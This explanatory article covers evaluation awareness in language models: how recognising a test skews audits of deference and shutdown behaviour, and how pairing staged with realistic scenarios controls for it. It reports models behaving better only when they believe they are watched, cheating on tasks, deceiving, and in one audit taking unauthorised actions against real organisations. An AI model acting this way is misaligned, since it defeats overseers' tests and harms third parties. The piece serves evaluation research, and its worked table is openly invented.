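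Recognition explained little of the natural variation in the model's misbehaviour. The researchers drew ten replies to each honeypot from the earlier snapshot, which misbehaved occasionally. Among replies that did not mention a test, the four latents predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, argues that recognition is not the main reason for the model's better results, because the model also improved on tests that could just as easily have been real requests.

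Even the direction of test recognition's effect on corrigibility is uncertain. In longer audit conversations, suppressing that recognition mostly made the model go along with harmful instructions rather than pursue aims of its own. A model in that state might accept a shutdown notice more readily than usual, but it might also obey an instruction to switch off its monitoring. Test recognition could therefore lower deference to oversight in shutdown scenarios and raise it in monitoring scenarios.

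### Later system cards and outside evaluators

Anthropic has repeated parts of this audit on newer models. It tracked SAE latents for test recognition and other concepts during the post-training of Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. *White-Box Interpretability*, part of an unofficial summary of that model's system card, reports that the model recognised a test without saying so in about 6.5% of audit turns. It also lists as a limitation that a latent's effects can change during post-training. A steering result from one snapshot may therefore not hold for the released model. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes a new test of suppressing this recognition, which made Mythos Preview's behaviour slightly worse. In the later Claude Opus 4.7, suppression raised deception by more than it had in earlier models.

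Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. According to Digital Applied (2026), about 24% of Claude Mythos 5's training episodes in certain coding environments showed hidden awareness of grading, which changed how the model presented its work but not the code itself.

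The system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model, uses a different measure. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects recognition of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that this measures how often recognition shaped a choice, but not whether it made the choice better or worse, or by how much.

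For Sonnet 4.5, researchers ranked latents by how much training had strengthened them, then suppressed them one at a time, alongside random controls. No 2026 system card appears to repeat this whole procedure, for deference or any other behavior.

Outside evaluators have even less to work with. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research, using ordinary API access and information from Anthropic. METR also investigated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, found that METR's 91-page report never uses the words "activation" or "interpretability". METR couldn't query the main model involved. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give any alignment assessment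 because the model so often said it was in a test.

Researchers can still run behavioural tests without access to a model's internals. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a honeypot prompt, telling the model that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. These tentative results come from one environment, but they suggest that staged tests are a poorer guide to Fable 5.2's behaviour elsewhere than to Fable 5.1's. peralice also saw Fable 5.2 cheat on a flawed coding task that was not built as a trap.

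### How far Anthropic relies on its tools

Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from fully explaining neural networks to safety work likely to produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so overseers who read only the written reasoning may miss more. Tools that translate activations into text now support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence. Showing that a latent represents a general disposition requires even more from these tools than monitoring does.

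*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which one language model turns a list of activations into a written description and another tries to rebuild the list from that description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was in a test but did not say so. The training rewards accurate rebuilding, not truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

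### Pairing staged scenarios with realistic ones

To control for test recognition, auditors should pair each staged scenario with a realistic one from ordinary use. Both should contain the same demand and give the model the same tools and permissions. Agent logs already include users who interrupt, correct or restrict an agent. Retraining notices are rarer, although an agent that reads company email might find a plan to move to a newer model. People should write any missing examples, since a language model's prose could activate the latent for machine-generated text.

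Researchers then record two latents on every prompt, the supposed deference latent and one for test recognition. If the recognition latent fires as strongly on the realistic half, those prompts probably still look staged to the model. Otherwise, the question is whether the deference latent still predicts behaviour among prompts with similar recognition. In this invented example, it does not:

| | Deference latent fires | Deference latent does not fire |
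|---|---|---|
| Recognition high | Defers on 72 of 80 (90%) | Defers on 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Recognition low | Defers on 10 of 20 (50%) | Defers on 40 of 80 (50%) |
| All prompts | Defers on 82 of 100 (82%) | Defers on 58 of 100 (58%) |

Overall, the model defers 24 points more often when the deference latent fires. Within each level of recognition the difference is zero, so recognition accounts for the whole 24-point difference. A set of only staged prompts would contain very few cases from the "Recognition low" row.

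With continuous strengths, a logistic regression does the same job:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α*ₖ* + β_D *D* + β_T *T*

Here *p* is the probability of deferring, *D* and *T* are the strengths of the deference and recognition latents, and α*ₖ* is a baseline for scenario family *k*. If β_D is 0.5, one more unit of *D* raises a 50% chance of deferring to about 62% when *T* stays the same. If β_D is near zero, the deference latent adds almost nothing to the prediction.

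A poor measure of recognition can make a useless deference latent look useful. Suppose the recognition latent misclassifies a random fifth of the prompts in the example. A gap of about 18 points then remains in each row, although the deference latent has no effect of its own. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a warning that prompt format can mislead classifiers that read test recognition from activations. A latent has the same weakness. Researchers should therefore measure recognition in several ways, for example with a group of latents, a direction computed from contrasting prompts, and written descriptions of the activations.

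Researchers can also intervene on the model to hold recognition fixed. On each staged prompt, they would set the recognition latents to the values they take on the matching realistic prompt, then steer with the deference latent. The deference and recognition directions may overlap. If their cosine similarity is 0.3 and both have length 1, adding 4 units of the deference direction also adds 1.2 units along the recognition direction, which the researchers must subtract. If steering still increases deference on both staged and realistic prompts, test recognition is unlikely to explain the effect.

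Realistic tests also need protection against real consequences. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a UK AI Security Institute cybersecurity test with internet access switched on. Researchers should stop an agent's commands from taking effect, as Biyani and colleagues did, and end the run there, before a failed command reveals that the situation is staged.
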